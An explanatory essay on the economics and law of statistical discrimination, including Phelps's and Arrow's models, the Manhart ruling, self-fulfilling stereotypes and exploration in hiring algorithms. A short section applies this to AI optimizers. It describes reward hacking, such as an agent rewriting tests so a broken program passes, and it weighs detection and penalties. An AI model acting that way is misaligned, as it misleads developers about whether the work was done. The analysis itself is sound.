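# Statistical discrimination theory and AI optimizers that use forbidden strategies

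## What is statistical discrimination, and what does it say about forbidden means?

Statistical discrimination is the practice of treating people differently by group because the group predicts something relevant that the decision-maker cannot observe directly. Suppose an employer is filling a job that takes six months to learn. She loses money on everyone who quits within a year, and she can't tell much from an interview about who will. She has nothing against women, but her records show that women have left this job sooner than men, on average. She therefore uses an applicant's sex, which is easy to observe, to predict who will quit, and she hires men. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, a survey of the economics, Fang and Moro (2010) describe a similar textbook case, in which employers hold back from training young women because they expect women as a group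 to be less attached to paid work.

In the United States she is breaking the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. *Sex as a bona fide occupational qualification*, a section of federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives almost exactly her reasoning, that women have higher turnover than men, as an example of an assumption that does not justify refusing to hire a woman.

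Proving that her records are right would not help her either. The leading case is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The Department employed about 2,000 women and 10,000 men, and it worked out from mortality tables and its own experience that the women would live a few years longer on average. Their pensions would therefore cost more, so it took monthly contributions from women that were 14.84% higher than those of comparable men. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer but still ruled against the Department. "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason," the majority wrote, for disqualifying an individual it does not fit. Many of the women would die as early as the average man, after receiving smaller paychecks throughout their careers and without getting any extra pension in return. The Department also argued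 that its costs really did differ by sex, but the Court replied that this argument might have worked only if Title VII contained a cost-justification defense, which it does not.

Chief Justice Burger raised a good objection in his dissent. An applicant for heavy labor can show that she is strong, whatever is true of women in general, but she cannot show in advance how long she will live. He thought sex was the only objective feature on which the Department could reliably base the difference in cost. Forbidden information is most useful in this situation, because no permitted information can replace it, and the majority held that the ban applies even here.

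Later decisions have followed the same rule. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) noted that the employer in *Manhart* bore women no animosity and relied on a seemingly accurate statistic, but lost because it would have treated an employee differently if she had been a man. Good intentions are not a defense either. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991) struck down a battery maker's policy of keeping women who could bear children out of jobs with lead exposure, which the company defended as protection for future children. Title VII has an exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification," a trait the job itself requires. The exception covers religion, sex and national origin but not race, and courts read it narrowly. In an earlier prison case, the justices allowed a rule that only men could guard certain areas of maximum-security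 men's prisons, but they still refused to let employers use sex as a stand-in for strength, even though it might be a fairly accurate one.

The law treats sex and race as forbidden means in hiring. A forbidden means is an input, action or strategy that a rule prohibits whether or not it works.

### Prejudice costs money and prediction makes it

The older economic account of discrimination is about taste-based discrimination, which means treating people differently by group out of dislike or preference, even at a cost to oneself. The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his *Nobel Lecture*, he recalled organizing his approach to prejudice around what he called discrimination coefficients, which measure an employer's distaste in money. Suppose a Black worker would bring in $30 an hour and will work for $24, and the employer's distaste amounts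 to $8 an hour. Hiring the worker would earn the employer $6 an hour, but to him it feels like losing $2, so he refuses and gives up the $6. In a 1993 remark quoted by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, Becker used himself as the example, saying that he loses if he passes over a cheaper and equally productive Black worker.

A rival without the distaste can hire that worker and keep the difference as profit. Given time and enough competition, she should be able to undersell the prejudiced firm and drive it out of business. The economist Kenneth Arrow remarked that Becker's theory "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain." Milton Friedman concluded that laws against job discrimination were unnecessary, since the market would deal with the problem. Donohue (2005), in *The Law and Economics of Antidiscrimination Law*, explains why the record of the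 American South makes this hard to believe. Textile mills there largely shut out Black workers for decades, even from low-skilled jobs they could plainly do, where the saving from hiring them was easy to notice. The exclusion ended only when Title VII took effect.

Economists have since revised the theory. In a 1995 model by Dan Black, workers have to spend time and money looking for jobs. If some employers refuse to hire women, women face a longer search and will accept lower pay, so even an unprejudiced employer can pay them less, and the prejudiced firms need not go under. There is also some evidence that competition reduces discrimination. Donohue reports a study by Black and Brainerd of 63 American industries between 1977 and 1994. In industries that a few firms had dominated, a rise of ten percentage points in import share went with a 6.6 percent fall in the part of the gender pay gap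 not explained by schooling and experience. Competition seems to reduce costly discrimination, but slowly, and sometimes too little to matter.

When the prediction is accurate, however, competition favors discrimination. An employer who uses the turnover records makes fewer expensive mistakes than a competitor who ignores them, and if the two firms are otherwise alike, the competitor falls behind. As Donohue puts it, statistical discrimination will persist to the extent that it is profitable. Discrimination can also be profitable when the customers are prejudiced. Airlines once hired young, unmarried, attractive women as flight attendants because they thought passengers liked it. The courts had to stop them, because an airline was unlikely to lose business by pleasing its passengers this way. Whether the market helps enforce a rule depends much more on whether breaking the rule is profitable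 than on the state of mind of the person breaking it.

But using the group label has to make the employer's predictions more accurate. Donohue doubts that employers' beliefs about groups that were long oppressed do this, since people notice the cases that confirm a stereotype and discount the ones that don't. A worker who is better than her group's average can also spend time and money to prove it, for example by earning a qualification. Where this takes little of either, the group label is much less useful to the employer.

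### Two founding ideas

Economists usually trace the theory to Edmund Phelps's 1972 paper and Arrow's 1973 paper, and often cite them together. Fang and Moro point out that the papers attribute inequality to different sources.

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. In one version of his model, one group is less productive on average, perhaps because its members went to worse schools. If two applicants have the same test score, the employer will expect less of the one from the less productive group, because the test is imperfect and he also relies on the group average. In the other version, the groups are equally productive, but the employer measures one of them less accurately. If a test has an average score of 70 and tracks men's ability closely but women's only loosely, a man who scores 90 is probably very good, while a woman who scores 90 may just have been lucky. The employer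 therefore marks her down toward 70, and for the same reason marks up a woman who scores 50. This hurts strong women and helps weak ones, but average pay for the two sexes comes out equal unless something else enters the model, such as employers who dislike risk.

In Arrow's model, the groups start out identical, and employers' belief that one group is less skilled creates the difference between them. Workers who expect no reward for acquiring a skill have little reason to acquire it, so the belief comes true. Arrow presented the idea at a Princeton conference in 1971, and Ashenfelter and Rees published the revised paper in *Discrimination in Labor Markets*.

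How much these mechanisms contribute to inequality in real labor markets is a separate question, and the version about measurement has had little support. Donohue quotes Altonji and Blank, who reviewed the research in 1999 and knew of no systematic study of whether employers judge women less accurately than men, or Black workers less accurately than white ones. The logic is still sound, because an employer profits from using a group label that carries information about something the employer cannot see.

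### What the theory leaves out

Statistical discrimination theory does not predict which groups will suffer. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, finds that economic theory does little to explain why people use race or sex as the label when many other traits might also carry information. She also warns against the cynical view that discrimination resulting from efficient inference is unfortunate but pointless to fight. In Arrow's model, the outcome is an inefficient coordination failure that leaves people worse off than they could be.

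For understanding forbidden means, it matters more that the theory doesn't predict whether an employer will break the rule. It shows that a prohibited practice is profitable, which gives her a reason to break it, but her decision also depends on enforcement and on her own values. If inspectors check every hiring decision and the fines are heavy, the practice stops being profitable. If nobody checks, it is as profitable as it was before the law existed. Some employers would refuse to judge a woman by her sex even if they were certain nobody would find out, because they think it is wrong or because they think people ought to obey the law. Two employers with the same records and the same potential gain can therefore act in opposite ways.

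*Manhart* shows that an employer can break the law without being penalized for it. The trial court had ordered retroactive relief for the women. The Supreme Court agreed that the Department had broken the law but set that order aside, partly because it feared what such liability could do to the nation's pension funds, so the Department paid nothing for the years already past. Justice Marshall objected that the women had earned this money and then had it taken from them illegally. An economist predicting what other employers did in those years would have wanted to know the likely penalty at least as much as the wording of Title VII.

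Some evidence suggests that law changes behavior, at least behavior that everybody can see. Donohue notes that American newspapers in 1960 were full of job advertisements that asked for applicants by race, sex and marital status, and that federal law now prohibits such advertisements. But he also thinks that statistical discrimination remains widespread despite being illegal. An advertisement is easier to prosecute than what a manager thinks as she sorts through applications.

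### From employers to AI systems

Almost all of this reasoning applies to any optimizer, meaning a person, firm, algorithm or training process that selects whatever scores highest on an objective. The objective is the quantity that is rewarded, such as profit for a firm, a test score for a student, or a number computed by a program for an AI system in training. When a forbidden means raises that quantity, the optimizer has the same reason to use it that the employer has to look at an applicant's sex.

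An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running programs, editing files or sending messages. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned reward. Optimization can happen in two places. The agent may work out that a prohibited step would help, or the training process may reinforce that step because it scored well, even if the model never weighed the rule against the gain. Similarly, a competitive market can fill up with firms that discriminate statistically even if few of their owners thought it through.

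Reward hacking is earning reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. For example, an agent told to fix a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead, which raises the score but leaves the program broken. The hiring case is only a loose parallel. An employer who relies on an accurate statistic gets what she wanted, workers who stay, and the law forbids it for reasons unrelated to her profit, whereas a reward hack leaves the developer with a higher score but no working program. Reward hacking is also a forbidden means only if someone has forbidden it. The two cases share an incentive to take the prohibited step, because the score is higher with it than without it.

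People can try to stop an optimizer from using a forbidden means in four broad ways. They can hide the forbidden information, as an employer does by removing names and sex from applications, though other details may reveal it. They can state a rule and threaten a fine for breaking it. With AI, they can penalize violations during training, which makes the model less likely to repeat the ones a monitor catches. Or they can change the objective so that the forbidden means no longer raises the score.

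The justices in *Manhart* pointed to a remedy of this last kind. They said their ruling would not stop an employer from setting aside equal contributions for every worker and letting each retiree buy the largest pension the money would buy. The employer's costs would then no longer depend on how long anyone lives, so it would gain nothing by charging women more. Chief Justice Burger pointed out that the costs of the insurance companies selling those pensions would still depend on how long their customers lived, and nothing required these companies to ignore women's longer average lifespan.

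## When does a forbidden means pay?

A ban on using group membership costs an employer money only if the group label would have improved one of her decisions. How often the label would do so depends on how much she can learn about applicants by permitted means. She can calculate the cost using the model in Edmund Phelps's *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (1972).

### Reading an imperfect test

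The employer cares about an applicant's skill, which she cannot observe. Within each group, skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance s², a measure of spread. She gives every applicant a test, and the score equals the applicant's skill plus a random error. The error averages zero, has variance e², and is unrelated to skill.

An applicant who scores well above the group's mean may be very skilled or may have been lucky. To judge which, the employer needs to know how much of the variation in scores comes from skill. Skill contributes s² to the variance and luck contributes e², so skill's share is s²/(s² + e²). If someone scores ten points above the group mean, the best guess is that this share of the ten points reflects skill. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, call this share the reliability of the test. They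 point out that an employer could in principle estimate it by comparing her workers' test scores with their later job performance.

Adding the real part of the ten points back to the group mean gives a weighted average:

expected skill = [s²/(s² + e²)] × score + [e²/(s² + e²)] × μ

The employer relies more on the group mean when the test is noisier. Economists still use this formula. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), a study of college expansion in India, uses it to set graduates' wages in its model.

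Now take two applicants with the same score whose groups have different means but are alike in s² and e². The score contributes equally to both estimates, so the estimates differ only because of the means:

gap in expected skill = [e²/(s² + e²)] × difference in group means

The gap disappears when the test is perfect, because e² is then zero, and equals the whole difference between the group means when the test is uninformative.

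Suppose Ana's group has a mean of 60, Ben's has a mean of 50, and s² and e² are both 100. The score and the group mean then each get a weight of one half. Ana and Ben both score 60. Ana's expected skill is 60, and Ben's is 55, halfway between his score and his group's mean. Hiring pays only if expected skill is above 57, because wages and training cost as much as 57 points of skill bring in. The employer therefore hires Ana and rejects Ben. An employer who took both to have a skill of 60 would also hire Ben and, on average, lose the value of 2 points of skill on him.

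The gain from the forbidden means, G, is the best result the employer can reach with every means minus the best she can reach with only permitted means. In this example, if she uses the label, she hires only Ana and earns 3. If she has to treat equal scores equally, she can hire both and earn 3 − 2 = 1, or hire neither and earn nothing. Her best permitted result is 1, so G is 3 − 1 = 2.

Next, suppose she buys a more accurate test, with e² of 25, and both applicants score 60 again. The score now gets a weight of 0.8. Ana's expected skill is still 60, but Ben's is 58, so the employer hires both whether or not she looks at the label. For this pair, G has fallen to zero. The label still makes Ben's expected skill 2 points lower than Ana's, but it no longer changes whom she hires.

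It would still change her decisions about some other applicants. With the noisy test, she would hire people from Ana's group who scored above 54 and people from Ben's group who scored above 64. With the accurate test, the cutoffs are 56.25 and 58.75. Someone from Ben's group who scores 58 still loses a job that someone from Ana's group with the same score would get, but the range of scores where this happens shrinks from ten points to two and a half.

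However, a better test does not always lower G. Suppose that hiring is profitable above 40 instead of 57 and that there is no test. The employer would then hire everyone from both groups, and the label would be useless to her. With a crude test, she would turn away some people with very low scores, and the label would help her decide which ones. She can count on G falling toward zero only as the test gets close to perfect.

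### When the test is less accurate for one group

The label can also be useful when the groups have the same average skill but the test is noisier for one of them. Fang and Moro attribute this case to Phelps. But Aigner and Cain (1974) explain in an early draft, *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, that he assumed the test was equally noisy for everyone and ability varied more among Black workers. By the formula above, this makes the test more reliable for Black workers, so a Black applicant with a high score would look better than a white applicant with the same score. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and assumed instead that the test was less reliable for Black workers. They based this on research showing that the SAT, the American college admissions test, predicted Black students' college grades less reliably than white students'.

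In their version, suppose that Ana's and Ben's groups both have a mean of 60 and a variance of 100, but the test noise has a variance of 100 for Ana's group and 300 for Ben's. The employer now gives Ana's score a weight of one half and Ben's a weight of one quarter. If both score 80, she expects 70 from Ana and 65 from Ben. If both score 40, she expects 50 from Ana and 55 from Ben. If she pays people what she expects of them, both groups still earn 60 on average. Onuchic shows that even without the bell curves, the employer's estimates for a group average out to the group's true mean as long as her beliefs are correct.

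Aigner and Cain wanted a model in which equally skilled groups end up with unequal average pay, so they added a dislike of risk. Their employer gets less and less satisfaction from each extra point of skill, which makes a bad surprise hurt more than an equally large good surprise helps. With the particular satisfaction function they chose, she does best by ranking applicants on

expected skill − k × remaining variance

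where k measures how much she dislikes risk. The remaining variance is how uncertain she still is about someone's skill after seeing the score, and it equals s²e²/(s² + e²). In the example, this is 50 for Ana's group and 75 for Ben's. If k is 0.04, she subtracts 2 points from everyone in Ana's group and 3 from everyone in Ben's, so average pay is 58 in one and 57 in the other.

Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect is large. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same schooling, which seemed too large a gap for employers' caution to explain. A large firm can absorb a few bad hires, and the employers who mind risk least would bid up the pay of the cheaper group, much as Becker's unprejudiced employers do. If the discount were large, someone would also have good reason to develop a test that worked equally well for both groups. Unless the discount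 is very large, the model also implies that the lowest-scoring Black workers earn more than white workers with the same scores, and they knew of no data showing this. They concluded that statistical theories were unlikely to explain much labor market discrimination under the usual assumptions about competition.

Their other model doesn't assume that employers dislike risk, and it is closer to how employers hire. In it, nobody below a cutoff gets a job. Suppose the employer in the last example wants only people whose expected skill is above 67. Someone from Ana's group then needs a score above 74, while someone from Ben's group needs one above 88. About 16% of Ana's group and about 8% of Ben's will get through, although the two groups are equally skilled. Aigner and Cain thought this model suited college admissions better than the labor market. Fang and Moro describe a related result by Cornell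 and Welch, who studied employers choosing the best candidates for a limited number of jobs. As the number of candidates per job rises, the probability that the group employers have better information about takes every job approaches one.

In *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018), Chambers and Echenique count two equally skilled populations as open to discrimination if some possible firm, with some set of tasks to fill, would pay them differently on average. In *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022), Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues connect this definition to Blackwell's theorem from the 1950s, which states that one source of information is more informative than another exactly when every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever the decision. They conclude that discrimination in this sense is inevitable if employers'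 information about the two populations really differs, because some possible firm would then pay them differently. The result does not establish how common such firms are or how large the difference in pay would be.

### Is it discrimination to pay people their expected productivity?

Aigner and Cain also argued that Phelps had not described economic discrimination. Economists usually say discrimination exists when equally productive workers get unequal pay. In Phelps's model, each worker is paid the employer's best unbiased estimate of what that worker will produce. If the employer in the first example paid Ben as much as Ana because their scores were equal, she would on average overpay Ben's group relative to Ana's. Aigner and Cain compare Ben's lower pay to the lower pay of a worker with less experience. They agree that discrimination may have caused the difference in average skill, but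 they place that discrimination earlier, in schooling and training.

This is a reasonable way to use the word "discrimination," but it leaves out an inequality that follows from Aigner and Cain's own algebra. In both groups, workers whose true skill is exactly 60 will score 60 on average. The employer will pay those in Ana's group 60 on average and those in Ben's group 55, because she pulls every score in Ben's group halfway toward 50. Equally able workers therefore earn different amounts, even though each group as a whole gets what it produces. Aigner and Cain call this inequality "profoundly disturbing," and they add that legal definitions of discrimination need not follow the economic one. American law doesn't follow it, since under *Manhart* an employer who relies on a correct group average can still be breaking the law.

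### Does better information reduce the use of the label?

If employers use the label because it is informative, they should stop using it when it isn't. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann, 2012) describes experiments in which the economist John List tested this at a sportscard show. List sent people to dealers' tables to buy a particular baseball card as cheaply as they could. The dealers' opening prices were about 30 percent higher for women, nonwhite buyers and older buyers than for young white men. The dealers could have been prejudiced, or they could have been guessing how much each buyer was willing to pay.

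In another experiment, sellers knew that the most each buyer could pay had been set at random, so a buyer's appearance carried no information about it. The difference in prices disappeared, but it came back when sellers were unsure how the limits had been set. Dealers also showed little sign of dislike when List gave them $5 to share with a partner whose race, sex and age they knew. They gave members of most groups about the same amount, and white women more. This is good evidence that these dealers used the label for prediction, though haggling over baseball cards is very different from hiring.

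Airbnb guests learn about listings from other guests' reviews. Laouénan and Rathelot (2022), in *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, found that hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2 percent less than other hosts for comparable listings in the same neighborhood. They estimated, from how prices changed as reviews accumulated, that the gap would disappear if guests could see everything that matters about a listing. They attributed about three-quarters of the gap to guests' mistaken beliefs about the average quality of minority hosts' listings. Reviews can help in two ways, by telling guests about the particular listing and by correcting their beliefs about the group. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) separates these effects formally. When beliefs about the group are already accurate, only the first effect remains.

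The evidence from hiring is more mixed. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analyzed 36,880 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and qualifications, which they had sent to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In jobs where employers can screen mostly on things they can verify, white men were about two percentage points more likely than the other applicants to get a callback. Adding an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap by 4.1 points, and adding programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. These estimates imply that either credential closes the gap completely, but they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs where employers rely mostly on their own judgment, such as many management jobs, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

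This supports the idea that good permitted information can displace the label if employers screen on it. But the researchers could randomize only the credentials, and jobs that call for judgment may differ from the others in other ways. The study also cannot show that employers were using accurate statistics. Braun and colleagues depart from Phelps by assuming that employers give their own impressions more weight than their accuracy warrants, because an employer who weighed her evidence correctly would rely less on impressions of people she found hard to judge.

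Altonji and Pierret found evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in a study that Lang and Lehmann also discuss. If employers use race only until they get to know their workers, the pay gap between Black and white men should shrink as the men gain experience. But when Altonji and Pierret controlled for the men's scores on a national survey's ability test, which employers presumably never saw, the gap grew with experience. Lang and Lehmann think employers could still be using race to predict productivity if the difference in productivity itself widens over time. They also report a common objection to the whole theory, that employers learn how good their workers are too quickly for a group label to matter for long.

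### Weighing the gain against the cost

Phelps's model shows how much an employer could gain by breaking the rule. To say whether she will, one has to compare the gain with what breaking the rule would cost her. The comparison below is a synthesis and not a result from the discrimination literature. An agent uses the forbidden means when

G > pF + n

Here p is the probability that someone detects and punishes the violation, and F is the size of the penalty, so pF is the expected penalty. This term comes from Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the expected punishment. The norm cost, n, is how much the agent itself disvalues breaking the rule, apart from any penalty. For an employer, it might be the most she would pay to avoid doing something she considers unfair.

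For Ana and Ben, G is 2. If the employer has no scruples and inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 to stop her, because a 10% chance of losing 20 is an average loss of 2. If inspectors catch only one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 40. If her scruples are worth 0.5 to her and inspectors catch one in ten, a penalty above 15 is enough. If her scruples are worth more than 2, she will follow the rule without any penalty.

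Someone who wants the employer to follow the rule can therefore change any of the three terms. Moral persuasion raises n, and inspections and fines raise pF. Neither changes G, so an employer without scruples goes back to using the label if the inspections stop. A more accurate test lowers G. Once G is zero for Ana and Ben, the employer gains nothing by breaking the rule in their case, even if no one is watching.

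Changing what she is rewarded for can also lower G. Suppose the government pays her a subsidy worth 3 points for every hire, so that hiring is profitable above 54 instead of 57. Even with the noisy test, Ben is now worth hiring, and G is zero for this pair. But she would now gain from using the label on applicants with lower scores, hiring people from Ana's group who scored above 48 and people from Ben's who scored above 58. To remove this temptation completely, the subsidy would have to make her profit independent of whatever the label predicts.

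The inequality can mislead when its assumptions fail. One of them is that a 10% chance of losing 20 is as bad as a certain loss of 2. An employer who dislikes risk would find the gamble worse, so a smaller penalty would deter her.

It also assumes that she knows the payoffs. Suppose she wrongly believes that Ben's group has a mean of 40. She then expects only 50 from Ben, and hiring both applicants looks like a loss of 4, so she thinks her best permitted choice is to hire neither. The label then seems worth 3 to her when it is really worth 2. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a penalty of 25 amounts to an expected loss of 2.5, which would deter an employer with accurate beliefs but not this one. Predicting her behavior requires knowing what she believes the gain and the risk of detection to be. Laouénan and Rathelot's estimate for Airbnb suggests that such mistakes can be large.

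The agent's values also have to stay the same when the penalties change. Suppose an employer's scruples are worth 1 to her and nobody enforces the rule. The government then introduces a fine with an expected cost of 0.5. If she comes to see the fine as a fee that entitles her to use the label, her scruples may disappear, which would lower the total deterrent from 1 to 0.5. For some values of G, she would then use the label when she would not have done so without the fine.

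Finally, the costs have to enter the objective of the person or system making the choice. A court may fine a company, but if the hiring manager's bonus depends only on how many new workers stay for a year, the fine does not change his financial incentives. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, a violation that would cost the developer a great deal of money is not penalized unless it also lowers the AI system's reward.

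## Can an optimizer settle on a forbidden means that has no real advantage?

In the examples so far, the group label was useful because the groups differed in average skill or in how accurately a test measured them. Employers can also come to rely on the label when the groups started out identical. This can happen because employers' beliefs are self-fulfilling, as in Arrow's model, or because employers draw a false conclusion from a few early hires and then stop collecting the evidence that would correct it.

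### Beliefs that come true

Arrow's model, as Fang and Moro set it out, begins with the cost of checking workers. A firm has to spend money to find out whether someone can do a skilled job, and it pays the skilled wage only to those who can. Their output therefore has to cover the checks on everybody else as well. If competition drives profits down to zero, the result is

skilled wage = value of a skilled worker's output − (cost of one check ÷ share of the group that is skilled)

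Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 and a check costs 2. If half of a group is skilled, the firm pays for two checks to find one skilled worker, which leaves a wage of 6. If only a quarter is skilled, it pays for four checks, which leaves a wage of 2. Workers whom employers expect to be unskilled therefore have less reason to train, so the expectation can come true. Fang and Moro notice a gap in this argument. A worker who knows he is unskilled would earn nothing in the skilled job, so he should never take it, and the firm would have nobody to screen out.

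Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury avoided this problem in a 1993 model. Workers decide whether to train, knowing what training would cost them. The employer then decides whom to put in a demanding job. She sees each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker has trained. The job pays the same to everyone who gets it, so untrained workers want it too.

Fang and Moro give the algebra for a case with three possible test results, which simple numbers can illustrate. A trained worker passes half the time and gets an unclear result half the time. An untrained worker fails two-thirds of the time and gets an unclear result one-third of the time. The job pays the worker 1. In both groups, workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer gains 1 from every trained worker she hires and loses 2 on every untrained one. She will hire anyone who passes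 and reject anyone who fails, so she only has to decide whether to hire workers with unclear results. Suppose she hires them if they are from group A and rejects them if they are from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the job with training | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chance of getting it without training | 1/3 | 0 |
| What training adds to expected pay | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of the group that trains | 2/3 | 1/2 |
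| Trained share of those with unclear results | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Employer's expected profit from hiring one of them | +1/4 | −1/5 |

Both policies turn out to be right. The employer breaks even on unclear results when four-sevenths (about 57 percent) of a group has trained. Group A is above that level because she accepts its unclear results, and group B is below it because she doesn't. The groups are equally able, and training costs them the same.

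Everyone would prefer group A's situation. The employer earns an average of 0.44 per worker from group A and 0.25 from group B, and the workers in A are better off too. But if one employer alone began accepting unclear results from group B, she would lose 1/5 on each of these hires, and B's workers would still face every other employer's stricter policy. A worker in group B who trains also improves employers' opinion of the whole group, but she gets no reward for that.

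For a single employer, then, the label has a real advantage. If the groups are the same size and she has to treat them alike, she does best by accepting every applicant with an unclear result. Using the label instead would gain her about 0.04 per applicant, which is G, the gain from the forbidden means. But if a ban makes all employers treat the groups alike in this way, workers in group B have as much reason to train as those in group A. Two-thirds of them will train, and G will fall to zero. If group A made up less than three-sevenths of the workforce, however, employers who couldn't use the label would reject every applicant with an unclear result, and the share of group A that trains would drop to one-half. The label would then be useless too, but only because group A had become worse off.

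Such traps exist only under some conditions. If an untrained worker cost the employer only 1 instead of 2, she would break even with 40 percent of a group trained. Half of group B trains even under the strict policy, so she would find its unclear results worth accepting, and her low opinion of the group would not last. But where a trap exists, it can be hard to leave. Fang and Moro describe a model by Levin in which discrimination persists for a long time even after the government improves the disadvantaged group's access to resources. Coate and Loury used their model to study hiring quotas, which can remove the difference between the groups or preserve it.

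In their model, group A loses nothing if group B catches up. Moro and Norman changed this by letting competition set wages and assuming that firms need both demanding and simple work. When more people in group A train, demanding work pays less and simple work pays more, so people in group B have less reason to train. The groups can end up specializing in different jobs, and group A then has something to lose from equality.

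### Beliefs that stay false

Employers in the Coate and Loury example are correct that fewer members of group B have trained. This is accurate statistical discrimination, because their beliefs match the actual difference between the groups, whatever caused it. Statistical discrimination can also be inaccurate, and wrong beliefs seem to explain most of the Airbnb price gap that Laouénan and Rathelot measured. Better statistics about group B would help an employer who has misjudged it, but they would only confirm what the employers in the Coate and Loury example already think.

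Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, show why false beliefs may persist even as results come in. Alice and Bob are equally able students, but their school is certain that Alice is less able. Suppose both score 80, with 60 points coming from ability and 20 from studying. If the school is sure that Alice's ability is worth only 50, it will conclude that studying adds 30 points in her case, and her scores will fit its beliefs. In the model, the school then assesses her more closely because it thinks effort is unusually effective for her, and she responds by working harder. If the labor market rewards only ability, she ends up working more than Bob and earning less. If it also rewards effort, her pay may catch up with his while the false belief remains, so a shrinking pay gap does not prove that a stereotype is fading. Echenique and Li assume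 that nothing can change the school's mind about ability, so their model explains why the results might never prove the school wrong but not why it would be so stubborn.

An employer with an open mind can also wrongly reject a group if she stops hiring from it too soon. Suppose workers from A and B both succeed 90 percent of the time. She hires one from each, and A's worker succeeds while B's fails. From then on, she always hires from the group with the better average so far. B's average stays at zero because she never hires from B again, and A's can never fall that low because it includes a success. The chance of starting this way is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and the reverse is just as likely. About 18 percent of employers who follow this rule would therefore shut out one group for good after two hires.

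The employer's mistake harms only the workers from B. She would do equally well if she ignored the label, so the true value of G is zero, but she thinks that using the label helps her avoid a group that always fails. Competition will not correct her mistake, because workers from A are as good as workers from B, so her rivals have no advantage over her, unlike the rivals of Becker's prejudiced employer.

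Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. On each turn, a player can exploit the option that has done best so far or explore another one to learn more about it. Exploring too much wastes turns on bad options, but exploring too little can leave the player with false beliefs.

### Experiments with people

Even a method that explores can produce false beliefs. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, by Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, shows this by simulating Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. The simulated player starts with the same wide range of possible success rates for each of four groups, averaging 50 percent. Each turn, it draws one possible rate at random for every group, picks the group with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs about that group.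 One success raises a group's expected rate to 67 percent and two raise it to 75 percent, while untried groups stay at 50. All four groups actually succeeded 90 percent of the time. But once the player had found one good group, it had little reason to learn more about the others, so over 40 turns it mostly chose that group and rated it above the rest.

People behaved similarly. In an online game, 399 participants picked helpers for a small business from four invented groups. Players earned a cent for each helper who succeeded, and in the main condition 90 percent did, whatever their group. Players who made their own choices picked their favorite group 22 times out of 40 on average and their least favorite 5 times. They later estimated that helpers from the top group would succeed 86 times in 100 and helpers from the bottom group only 42 times. For other players, the program chose ten helpers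 from each group. These players also ranked the groups, as one would expect from chance differences in the results, but their estimates only ranged from 93 for the top group to 76 for the bottom.

In a follow-up with 2,005 participants, some people only watched another player's choices and results. Their estimates for the groups differed slightly more than the estimates of people who chose for themselves. The lopsided sample therefore seems to cause the false beliefs, even in people who did not pick it. When the groups' success rates really differed, ranging from 10 to 90 percent, players found the best group and judged most groups more accurately. The false beliefs were most common when they did not hurt the players' results.

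In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske turned this into a hiring game with 20 real occupations and 1,310 participants. Again, all applicants were equally likely to succeed. Players sorted the groups into different kinds of work and generalized from one job to similar ones. A player who found that Rekus made good custodians might then hire them as cashiers and dishwashers. Some players came to see one group as competent but untrustworthy and another as trustworthy but incompetent.

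Another experiment with 807 people tested three ways to encourage exploration. Some players earned a bonus for trying groups they had rarely hired. Others faced a lower success rate, so they were less likely to settle on the first group that succeeded. For the rest, a travel restriction made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three changes made hiring more even, including in later questions about imaginary new applicants. They also reduced the differences players saw between the groups, though less strongly. Bai and colleagues caution that online workers may not behave like real hiring managers.

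The travel restriction was like a ban in that it stopped players from always hiring from their favorite group. It worked partly because their beliefs were false, and every hire from another group gave them a chance to find that out. A temporary ban would do less to change the mind of the employer who rejected Ben in the earlier example, because her belief about his group was correct.

### A hiring algorithm that values exploration

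*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested the idea on real applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The researchers built two algorithms for choosing whom to interview, both of which updated their predictions as results came in. The first picked the applicants it predicted the company was most likely to hire after an interview. The second added credit for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it chose the one whose prediction was less certain, because interviewing that person would provide more information.

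| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm using prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm that also valued exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm had no diversity goal. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the company had less experience with people like them, which made the algorithm's predictions about them less certain. A version that could not see race, ethnicity or sex still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, so the gain in diversity did not depend on using the forbidden labels.

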